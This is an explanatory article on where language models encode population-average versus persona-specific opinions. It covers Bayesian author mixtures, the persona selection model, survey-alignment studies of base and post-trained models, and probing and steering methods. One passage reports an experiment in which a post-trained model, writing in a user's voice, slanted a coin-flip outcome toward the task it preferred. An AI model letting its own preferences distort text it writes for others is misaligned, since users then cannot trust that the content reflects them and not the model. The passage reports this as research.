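# Where language models represent average and persona-specific opinions

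## How a model trained on many authors can hold their opinions

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In pre-training, developers run the network on an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. This produces a base model. Most developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. The result is a post-trained model, the kind people use in Claude or ChatGPT.

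Pre-training text comes from many writers who disagree with one another, and the network usually isn't told who wrote what. When a document reaches a contested question, good prediction depends on both how people in general answer it and how this kind of writer answers it. An answer distribution is the share of people who choose each possible answer, and the population average is the answer distribution for everyone. An author type is a kind of writer, such as the supporters of a party or the members of an age group, whose texts share opinions and style. A persona is the author type or character that a prompt names or implies and that the model then writes as. Finding the population average and a persona's departure from it inside a network requires some knowledge of how the network works.

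### The path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that later work builds on: no layer replaces the vector. Each one reads from it and adds its own output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), put into words, one layer does this:

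stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads that work in parallel, copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's stream separately and transforms the information already there. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes information as traveling up through the layers at each token and sideways from past tokens to the present one.

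Suppose a post opens with "As a lifelong union member" and forty words later reaches "I think the strike is". The model predicts the next word from the stream at "is", which started as the embedding of "is" and held nothing about unions. Attention heads have to bring that information in from earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a head at layer 3 can draw only on what the earlier tokens' streams contain at layer 3. Anything the network works out about the author at an earlier token must be in that token's stream before a head can carry it onward. So it matters how deep in the network information appears, where depth is a layer's position as a share of all layers (layer 24 of 96 is at 25%).

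After the last layer, a linear step called the unembedding turns the final stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues add that what one layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and that different layers can write to different subspaces without interfering with each other. The architecture therefore allows a transformer to keep a population average and a persona's correction to it separate, but it also allows the model to blend them early and keep only the result.

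### Why predicting text rewards inferring its author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) made the argument with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the last third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, so an A-author's article expresses only beliefs from A, even though the encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent. A network that infers the author from the opening lines will therefore predict the rest of the article better.

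Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on them without author labels. A linear model predicted the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average state from A-articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas also describes a 2017 study by Radford and colleagues that found a similar result in a simple case with real text. In a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single neuron predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron's value high or low controlled the sentiment of generated reviews.

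For opinions, the ideal prediction is a mixture over author types:

p(answer | text) = sum over types of p(type | text) × p(answer | type)

The weight p(type | text) follows from Bayes' rule. Multiply each type's share among authors by the probability that such an author would have written this text, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. Take an invented claim, that the town should close its centre to cars, and a text that opens with a complaint about parking:

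| Author type | Share of authors | Agrees with the claim | Likelihood of the text | Share × likelihood | Weight after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Bus riders | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Drivers | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

Before the model reads any text, its prediction is the population average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54. After the complaint, the prediction falls to about 0.34. A second complaint with the same likelihoods would lower it to about 0.21.

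The figure of 0.34 is an average across types of author, weighted by how likely each type is, and nobody in this town agrees at that rate. A network that considered only the most likely type, drivers, would give 0.10. The population average needs no separate storage, because the formula returns it when the text carries no information about its author. But a network could also store that average, 0.54, and subtract 0.20 to produce the same output.

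Training pushes the network towards the mixture because it scores each prediction by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows that when each sequence comes from a freshly drawn source, the Bayesian mixture is the one predictor with the lowest expected loss, and that any other predictor loses more in proportion to how far its probabilities are from the mixture's. In the town example, a predictor that ignored the complaint and stuck to 0.54 would lose about 0.12 bits more per question.

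Small transformers come close to this ideal. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the sequences came from three families of artificial source and were not labelled by family. After four tokens, four-layer models trailed the ideal mixture by 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits in two runs. The networks also learned how common different sources are, which corresponds to the shares in the table. For an ideal predictor of coin flips, restricting the coin's bias to 0.2 or 0.8 saves 2.290 bits over 256 flips compared with treating every bias as equally likely. The transformers saved 2.293 bits. The networks had at most 26 million parameters and used at most 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke expect the match to fail where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, which may well be true of web text.

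Large models can sometimes identify an individual author from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave current post-trained models one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Success depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. The author types in a mixture could therefore, in principle, be as narrow as one person. However, these models were answering a direct question, often after written reasoning, which is quite different from using the same information to predict the next word without such reasoning.

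### Why a good prediction does not reveal the method

The formula describes what an ideal predictor outputs. Nothing so far supports reading it as a procedure in which early layers estimate the author type and later layers look up that type's answer. Feder and Urbanke write of their own results, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, argues more generally that two models with identical behaviour can perform radically different computations.

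There are also specific reasons to doubt the two-step version. According to *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), training does not clearly favour inferring a hidden variable separately from making the prediction that uses it, and a transformer ordinarily does both jointly. Forcing the separation with a bottleneck made the hidden variable easier to extract, but the models still had trouble generalising. Attention slightly resembles the formula because each head computes a weighted average, and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) compares the two. But this does not make attention weights probabilities of author types, because a head computes its weights by matching vectors, and a large weight on a token may barely affect the output.

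The same work distinguishes how probable a hypothesis is from how much it matters to the prediction. If cyclists and drivers agreed about the town library, telling the two groups apart would not improve a network's predictions of their answers about it. So a network may contain a clear signal of the author's type that does not affect its answer to a given question. Probes, simple models trained to read a property from the network's activations, can find such a signal, but only intervening on the activations can show whether the answer depends on it.

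### Three senses of belief

Writers on this subject use "belief" for three things: what a population says, as in the 0.54 above; what a persona would say, such as a driver's 0.10; and what the model itself treats as true, whoever is speaking.

In a sample that Andreas took from an early post-trained version of GPT-3, a character's belief differs from what the text presents as true. The prompt described a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber, watched by Pat, who had never seen the demonstration. The model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then correctly added that this was wrong. The correction still doesn't clearly show what the model treats as true, because it is in the voice of a narrator, who is another author.

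Andreas argued that a model trained on people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs as a whole, only those of the individual agents it is imitating at the moment. Later findings complicate this view. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews findings that true and false statements differ along a roughly linear direction in activation space, and that pushing activations along it makes models more truthful. These findings are evidence of a truth signal, but they don't yet show that it holds steady when the persona changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is hard to test. A description of a situation can easily act as an instruction to role-play, so an experimenter who changes the context can't readily tell whether the model's belief has changed or it is playing a new role.

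### The persona hypothesis of 2023

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that a model can get a truth signal from training text that nobody has labelled true or false by modelling its authors. They suggested that truthful sources share features such as formality and agreement with certain facts. A model can group these sources into a truthful persona, infer from the context whether that persona is writing, and answer accordingly. The hypothesis also holds that this works only if the truthful authors in the training data have features in common.

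Joshi and colleagues tested the first half on Alpaca, a post-trained model, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe given only the question predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful. Its weighted F1 score peaked at about 65% at layer 17, which is modestly above chance. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and training it on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. They note that "no" is often the right answer in this set of questions, so part of the gain could come from a habit of saying no.

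For the second half of the study, Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on arithmetic equations. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one (addition and subtraction, for example), and each agent had its own probability of using the true meaning of each operator. In one version of the data, some agents were truthful about all operators, which created a truthful persona. In the other, agents were truthful about different operators, so there was no such persona. The researchers then tested how the network completed equations for an agent on an operator it had never seen that agent use. With a truthful persona in the data, the network completed the truthful agent's equations correctly. Without one, it tended to complete the most truthful agent's equations with false answers, because the most similar agent in training happened to use the false meaning of that operator.

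In another test relevant to how averages and personas might coexist, Joshi and colleagues trained separate probes on the last layer, just before the answer, to read off the true result and the false result. Across four agents, the probes recovered the true result 92 to 100% of the time and the false one 79 to 96%, whichever kind of agent was speaking, compared with at most 48% for unrelated control answers. They concluded that the network computes both answers and then picks one to suit the persona. The result fits that explanation better than one in which the network identifies the speaker first and computes only that speaker's answer. But a probe on the last layer detects what is present at the end and gives little evidence about the order of events. The experiment also made the task easier for the network by giving every agent its own name token.

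### The persona selection model of 2026

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, give the current statement of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit Andreas and others for its substance and extend it to post-trained models. Pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, because continuing a story about two rival colleagues, for example, takes some model of what each of them knows and wants. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Formally, the persona selection model has the same structure as the mixture formula. A base model carries a distribution over personas, and each training example counts as evidence, raising the weight of personas that would have given that reply and lowering the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further.

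Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a post-trained model does, or that it is one consistent character. They also do not attribute the Assistant's beliefs to the network itself. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement for general readers, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing that of Hamlet, who isn't real either.

If post-training selects among personas, they should already exist in base models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits, including malice and sycophancy, in saved stages of the base model OLMo-3-7B. They found usable directions in the activations within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and adding those early directions to the finished post-trained model still shifted its behaviour. These are character traits rather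 than the opinions of social groups, so applying the result to author types is an extrapolation. A persona may also exist in a base model without showing in its behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a base model whose pre-training was designed to instil values in a persona did only slightly better than an ordinary one on a test of those values (52.1% against 49.3%), and most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

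An experiment by Marks and colleagues fits this account less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one of which the model prefers, and had the model continue the user's message. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model mostly stayed near even odds across fifty variants. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text written in the user's voice.

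If opinions leak in the same way, a post-trained model asked to answer as a driver may give a driver's answer shifted towards the Assistant's opinion. With no persona in the prompt, the model would answer a contested question with the Assistant's view, which may be far from the population average even if the network encodes that average accurately.

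## What models answer for a whole population and for named groups

Opinion surveys record what share of a population, and of each group within it, chose each answer, so researchers can compare a model's output with them directly. They put a survey question to the model, with or without a persona, convert the response into a distribution over the answers, and measure how far that distribution is from the human one. Each step can change the result, and some apparent findings about whose opinions a model represents came from the method rather than the model.

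### Turning output into an answer distribution

Most later work adapts a method from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built OpinionQA, which pairs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Each prompt gave a question with lettered options and stopped where the answer letter should come. The researchers took the probability of each letter as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, which gave a distribution over the answers from a single run of the model.

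"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The gap between a model's answers and the US public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Post-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans, and one of them gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%. Naming a group in the prompt moved the answers only modestly towards that group's.

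A second way is to have the model answer freely as a respondent many times, then sort its replies into the survey's options. This avoids using option letters, but it takes many runs and introduces some sorting errors. A third way is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. This tests what the model can report about a population, which may differ from how it answers when it plays a member of that population.

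### Measuring the distance

Let H(i) be the share of people who chose option i, and M(i) the model's probability for it. Three measures are common:

KL divergence = sum over options of H(i) × log2(H(i) / M(i))

total variation = half the sum over options of |H(i) − M(i)|

Wasserstein distance = sum over the gaps between neighbouring options of |people's total up to the gap − model's total up to the gap|

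KL divergence is the extra log loss, in bits, from predicting people's answers with the model's probabilities instead of the true shares. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein distance also counts how many options that probability has to move across, so it only makes sense when the options are ordered.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reprints an OpinionQA question about how safe people think their community is from crime, along with the answers of Americans who describe their religion as "nothing in particular". The first row below gives those answers. The three models are invented.

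| | Very safe | Somewhat safe | Not too safe | Not at all safe | KL (bits) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.258 | 0.557 | 0.146 | 0.039 | | | |
| Model A | 0.458 | 0.357 | 0.146 | 0.039 | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 0.258 | 0.357 | 0.146 | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Model C | 0.258 | 0.557 | 0.184 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Models A and B each misplace 20% of the probability, so they tie on total variation. B misplaces it by two options instead of one, so its Wasserstein distance is twice as large. Model C is close on every option, but it gives almost no probability to an answer that 3.9% of people chose, and KL divergence penalizes this so heavily that C scores worse than A. Santurkar and colleagues divided the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value (three, for four options) and subtracted the result from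 one. On that scale even model B scores 0.87, which makes its match to the population look better than it is.

None of these measures can correct for bias in how a model's answers are obtained. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and two colleagues put multiple-choice survey questions to 39 models and found that the order and labels of the options governed the answers. After they adjusted for this, the models tended strongly towards equal probabilities for all options. Such a model seems closest to the group whose answers are most evenly divided, whatever text the model was trained on.

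The effect can look like a political leaning. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports how far equal probabilities are from several groups' real answers to 59 economic questions. The total variation distance is 0.235 for very conservative Americans and 0.343 for very liberal ones, so a model that had no information and gave every answer equal probability would look conservative on these questions.

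### Separating the average from the group difference

A distance to one group's answers also mixes two kinds of error. For a question people can agree or disagree with, the share of a group that agrees splits exactly into two parts:

p(group, question) = average(question) + difference(group, question)

The first part is the population average, and the second is each group's difference from that average. A group-blind baseline sets every difference to zero, so it gives every group the population average.

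Suppose two groups of equal size agree with one statement at rates of 0.80 and 0.70, and with another at 0.30 and 0.20. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, each of them 0.25 away from the overall mean of 0.50. The groups are only 0.05 away from the average for their question. The variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, so about 96% of all the variance lies between questions. Here is how five predictors would do:

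| Predictor | First statement | Second statement | Mean error | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind baseline | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Differences at 70% of true size | 0.785, 0.715 | 0.285, 0.215 | 0.015 | 0.998 |
| Differences doubled | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Differences reversed | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| True differences, averages 0.10 too high | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

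A predictor that reverses every group difference still correlates with the survey at 0.92, so a high correlation across many questions is very weak evidence that a model captures group differences. Doubling the true differences produces the same error as ignoring groups, and exaggerating them further increases the error. A better test subtracts each question's average from both the model's answers and the survey's, then compares what is left.

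*Population Fidelity* (2026) tested a baseline that gave every demographic group the centre of the survey's answers. The baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92 out of 1 for accuracy, and matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model run and prompting mode. The study also scored the structure of differences between groups separately, and this was the models' weakest component in 159 of the 164 combinations.

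The baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes its average from the same survey it is scored on, whereas the model has to supply its own. In the last row of the table, the predictor has the group differences exactly right but still scores worse than the baseline because its averages are off. A model that scores worse than a group-blind baseline may therefore still contain some information about groups. The result shows only that the model's total error is larger than the error from ignoring groups.

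### Matched base and post-trained models

Grief-Albert and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of base and post-trained models. They tested the base and post-trained versions of three open models, Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B. The questions, each with four options, came from a September 2019 American Trends Panel survey on economic inequality. The models answered once with no group named and once for each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

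The researchers tested models on two tasks. In the first, emulation, a model answered each question 100 times in free text as a survey participant, without seeing the answer options. Another language model then sorted the answers into those options, and on a sample it agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time. Base models received the start of an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat." Post-trained models received an instruction to answer as a person with that attribute would. In the second task, estimation, the models saw the options and stated the whole distribution of answers as percentages.

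The two error columns below are Wasserstein distances, averaged over the seven conditions. For the last two columns, the researchers measured the total variation between the answers of each of the 15 pairs of groups. They then checked whether the pairs far apart in the survey were also far apart in the model, and how large the model's distances were compared with the human ones.

| Model | Error, emulation | Error, estimation | Rank correlation of group distances | Size of group distances (people = 1) |
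|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.457 | 0.492 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.703 | 0.422 | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.415 | 0.605 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.35 | 2.01 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.59 | 2.06 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.582 | 0.582 | | |

When the models answered as respondents, the base models came closer to the survey than their post-trained versions in every condition. The distances between groups were about 70% of their human size in the base models' answers and twice their human size in the post-trained models' answers. When asked to state the distribution of answers instead, the post-trained models did better than the base models, though only barely at 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger post-trained model tested only on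 this task, had the lowest error, at 0.267.

The gap between the tasks is largest in the post-trained Qwen and Olmo-32B models, which could describe a group's opinions far more accurately than they could answer as a member of that group. A model that does poorly when answering as a Democrat may therefore still have information about Democrats' opinions.

The base models' lead is less impressive on total variation, where they averaged between 0.248 and 0.274, against 0.271 for equal probabilities. They beat equal probabilities in only 11 of 21 comparisons on this measure, compared with 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance. They seem to put answers in roughly the right region of the scale without getting the share for each answer right.

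The 70% figure probably understates how much the base models compress group differences, because sampling noise inflates the distances between groups. About 80 to 90 of every 100 base-model answers were usable, and with samples of that size, two groups with identical, evenly spread opinions would still appear roughly 0.1 apart by chance. The distances also have no direction, so swapping the Democrats' answers with the Republicans' would leave that pair's distance unchanged. The questions were about economics, where opinion follows party lines, and Grief-Albert and colleagues note that less partisan topics could turn out differently.

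Drawing on the persona selection model, they suggest that the post-trained models have trouble because a model asked to answer as a Republican simulates the Assistant playing a Republican, rather than simulating a Republican directly. They also give a simpler explanation that doesn't involve personas, which is that post-training makes all output less varied. By one measure of shared word pairs, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another than the base models' answers, even at a sampling temperature meant to encourage variety. Both explanations predict this, and they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

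### Larger tests against real surveys

The Pew Research Center tested digital twins, which are synthetic respondents that each imitate a particular real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reported that surveys of these twins estimated overall public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) compared synthetic respondents with Pew's human samples and found that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

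A Pew Research Center guide to AI in polling gives a similar summary of earlier studies, in which AI estimates reduced groups to stereotypes and understated how much the public disagrees. Both faults can occur together if nearly all simulated Republicans give one answer and nearly all simulated Democrats give another, which leaves too much disagreement between the groups and too little within them.

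In the widest comparison, *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave persona prompts to three leading models and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' group-specific answers were less accurate than a baseline that gave every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

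Some of that loss could come from wrong averages, as in the last row of the earlier table. But Ratto also found errors in the differences between groups. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and they understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Two models could misrepresent the same group in opposite ways on the same question, which makes it hard to attribute these errors to one stereotype that all the models learned from the same web text.

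Simulated Korean citizens did even worse in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), where the average gap between a persona group and its human counterpart was 29 percentage points across eight questions. When one human group favoured a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. Where the human groups differed by more than five points, reversals outnumbered matches 19 to 14. Shrinking the differences between persona groups would not fix answers like these, because so many of the differences are in the wrong direction.

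### Why studies find group differences both exaggerated and flattened

If post-trained models tend to give each group its most common answer, that would explain much of the disagreement between studies. A model that always gave the majority answer would exaggerate differences between groups whose majorities disagree and erase differences between groups whose majorities agree. For example, if 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the model would show 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. If 80% and 60% agree, it would show 100% for both, and the 20-point difference would disappear. This tendency would also produce nearly universal answers, as in Pew's test. In the Korean study, at least one group was near 0% or 100% on six of the eight questions, while the human shares were much less concentrated.

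Giving the most common answer is a reasonable way to guess what one person will say. If 60% of a group agree, "agree" is the best guess for every member, but a survey made of those guesses shows 100% agreement. How researchers ask for the answers therefore has a large effect. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared asking models for a whole distribution with asking for one answer at a time. It measured the difference from human answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions. On the World Values Survey, the divergence was 0.037 to 0.046 when models gave a whole distribution and 0.23 to 0.38 when they gave one answer at a time.

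Base models err in the other direction. They sample from a broad range of continuations, and one earlier line such as "I am a Democrat" may shift that range only slightly. In the mixture formula, the model would still give weight to other types of author. But the wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference between base and post-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked post-trained models for the response that "a person" with the attribute would give, which invites a typical answer. They gave base models no such instruction.

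A demographic label also predicts an individual's opinions poorly. Hu and Collier found that persona attributes usually explain less than 10% of the variance in how people label text, as reviewed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026). A model that treats a demographic label as decisive will make each group too uniform and, where the groups' majorities differ, exaggerate the differences between groups. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that personas help most on questions that divide people. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model often gives that answer by default, and each added attribute may move it away from that answer.

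*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) gave two open post-trained models the profiles of American respondents to the World Values Survey, in more than 70,000 pairs of a respondent and a question. Personas brought no clear improvement overall. Accuracy barely changed on most questions but fell substantially on a small set of questions and for some underrepresented groups, which an average over all questions would hide.

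The topic also matters, though the evidence on how is mixed. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they kept most group differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. This is likely because circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, whereas attitudes vary widely within every group. Six of the eleven models, for example, would lead a researcher to conclude that Americans of Mexican origin consider American ancestry less important to being truly American than those of English origin do, but respondents reported the reverse.

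Ratto's results partly conflict with this. In that study, the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, which are closer to circumstances than to attitudes, but sharpened differences by education, sex and race. Perhaps any model can learn from text that income predicts owning a home, while people write less about trouble getting a doctor's appointment. Neither study tests that explanation, and the two also used different models and surveys.

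### What training on survey data improves

If the trouble is partly that models produce typical answers instead of distributions, training them on distributions should help. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers. Each training prompt names a group and asks a question, and training moves the model's probabilities for the options towards the shares of that group who chose them. This discourages the model from putting all its probability on the most common answer, because doing so would score badly.

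Training reduced the gap between the models' answers and human answers by up to 46% compared with the baselines. It also narrowed the gap for surveys and groups that were absent from the training data. However, the 46% combines the average and the group difference, so better averages alone could account for much of it.

Predictors other than language models also benefit from survey data. In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024), conventional statistical models trained to predict answers from demographic details often outperformed post-trained language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In *Necessary for What?*, a reference model trained on respondents' answers recovered most group differences in circumstances and somewhat fewer of the differences in attitudes.

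Training on SubPOP also improved the models' answers for groups that were absent from the training data, so the models must have combined what they learned about other groups with knowledge from pre-training. The base models probably already contained some of this information but did not use it well in their ordinary answers. That would fit with later experiments in which probes recover a group's opinions from the activations more accurately than the model's own answers reflect them.

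## How layers are probed and altered, and how results are checked

To find out whether a model contains more information about a group than its answers show, researchers have to read its activations and change them. One example can run through all the tools. Take the earlier survey question about how safe people's community is from crime, and ask it of two personas. Each prompt gives a respondent's party, then the question with its options, then the cue "Answer:". The prompts differ in one word, "Democrat" or "Republican". To keep the arithmetic short, merge the options into "safe" and "not safe", and suppose these shares answer "safe" (all four numbers are invented):

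| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Model's answer | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The survey shows a 12-point gap, while the model's answers show a 2-point gap. The network may not represent the other 10 points, or it may represent them without using them in its answers.

### Recording the activations

Researchers first run the model on each prompt and save its vectors at a chosen token and layer. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, recorded the base model Mistral-7B at 1,089 locations: the residual stream at 33 points, the output of each of 1,024 attention heads, and the output of each of 32 MLPs. Each residual stream vector has 4,096 numbers, and each head's output has 128.

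The choice of token matters just as much. At the word "Republican", the two prompts already differ in the embedding, so telling them apart is trivial. At the last token, both prompts have the same text, so any difference between the two streams came in through attention, though it may still be only a copy of the word.

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) instead averaged the activations over all the tokens a model generated, excluding the prompt. The average describes a whole text, but it can't show which words the signal came from.

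### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight and adds up the results. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted probes of this form:

prediction = w · x

loss = sum over prompts of (true value − prediction)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Fitting means choosing the weights w that minimize the loss. Here the true value would be the share of a group that answered "safe". The last term, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples could usually fit any set of answers perfectly, including random ones. Kim and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1,000 and chose 1. To predict a whole answer distribution, a researcher fits one set of weights per option and rescales the predictions to sum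 to one.

Researchers fit a separate probe at every layer and plot its error on held-out data against depth. Two reference lines help interpret the curve. One is the error of the model's own answer, and the other is the error of the group-blind baseline, which gives every group the same average. If the curve is flat up to layer 10 of 32 and then falls until layer 14, a linear formula can recover the answers from layer 14 onward, or 44% of the way through the model. Layers 11 to 14 didn't necessarily work out the answers, because the information may have been there earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at an earlier token.

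### Splitting a vector into features

A probe can only find a property that the researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. In its basic form, it rewrites a vector h as a list of features f and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(E h + c)

rebuilt h = D f + d

loss = (squared distance between h and rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of f)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually far more features than numbers in h, but the λ term keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. Each feature's direction is a column of D. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it. For example, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features that detect whether a model recognises the entity in its prompt (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025).

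For the survey question, subtracting the Democrat prompt's features from the Republican prompt's would reduce the difference between the two streams to a fairly short list of features plus a rebuilding error. A feature that is active for Republicans, whatever the question, may represent the persona itself. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for features of this kind in attention heads in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* The names given to features should be treated with caution, though, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently meaningful features from transformers with random weights.

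### Steering and patching

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation for one persona minus the average for the other, taken over many questions. With α = 1, the edit then moves the average Democrat activation to the average Republican one. The direction of a sparse autoencoder feature can also serve as v. Steering always shifts the output of a probe at that layer by α(w · v), so a change in the probe's output is not evidence that the steering worked. The test is whether the model's answer changes. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that removes the part of h along one concept's direction and adds the same amount along another's, so there is no α to tune.

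Activation patching uses a real activation from another prompt. The procedure in Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs. Let the Republican prompt be the donor and the Democrat prompt the recipient. The first run saves the donor's activations, and the second gives the recipient's ordinary answer. The third repeats the recipient's run with one activation x moved towards the donor's activation d. In Robbani's notation:

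x' = x + α(d − x)

With α = 1, this replaces x completely. Robbani scores the result by how much closer it brings the answer to the donor group's survey answer:

shift = (distance before the patch) − (distance after the patch)

If the patch moves the model's answer from 0.75 to 0.74, the distance to the Republicans' 0.68 falls from 0.07 to 0.06. Changing the word in the prompt moves the answer to 0.73, a shift of 0.02, so the patch has half the effect of a complete change of persona. But even the complete change has a very small effect, so we could conclude little from a patch with no detectable effect here.

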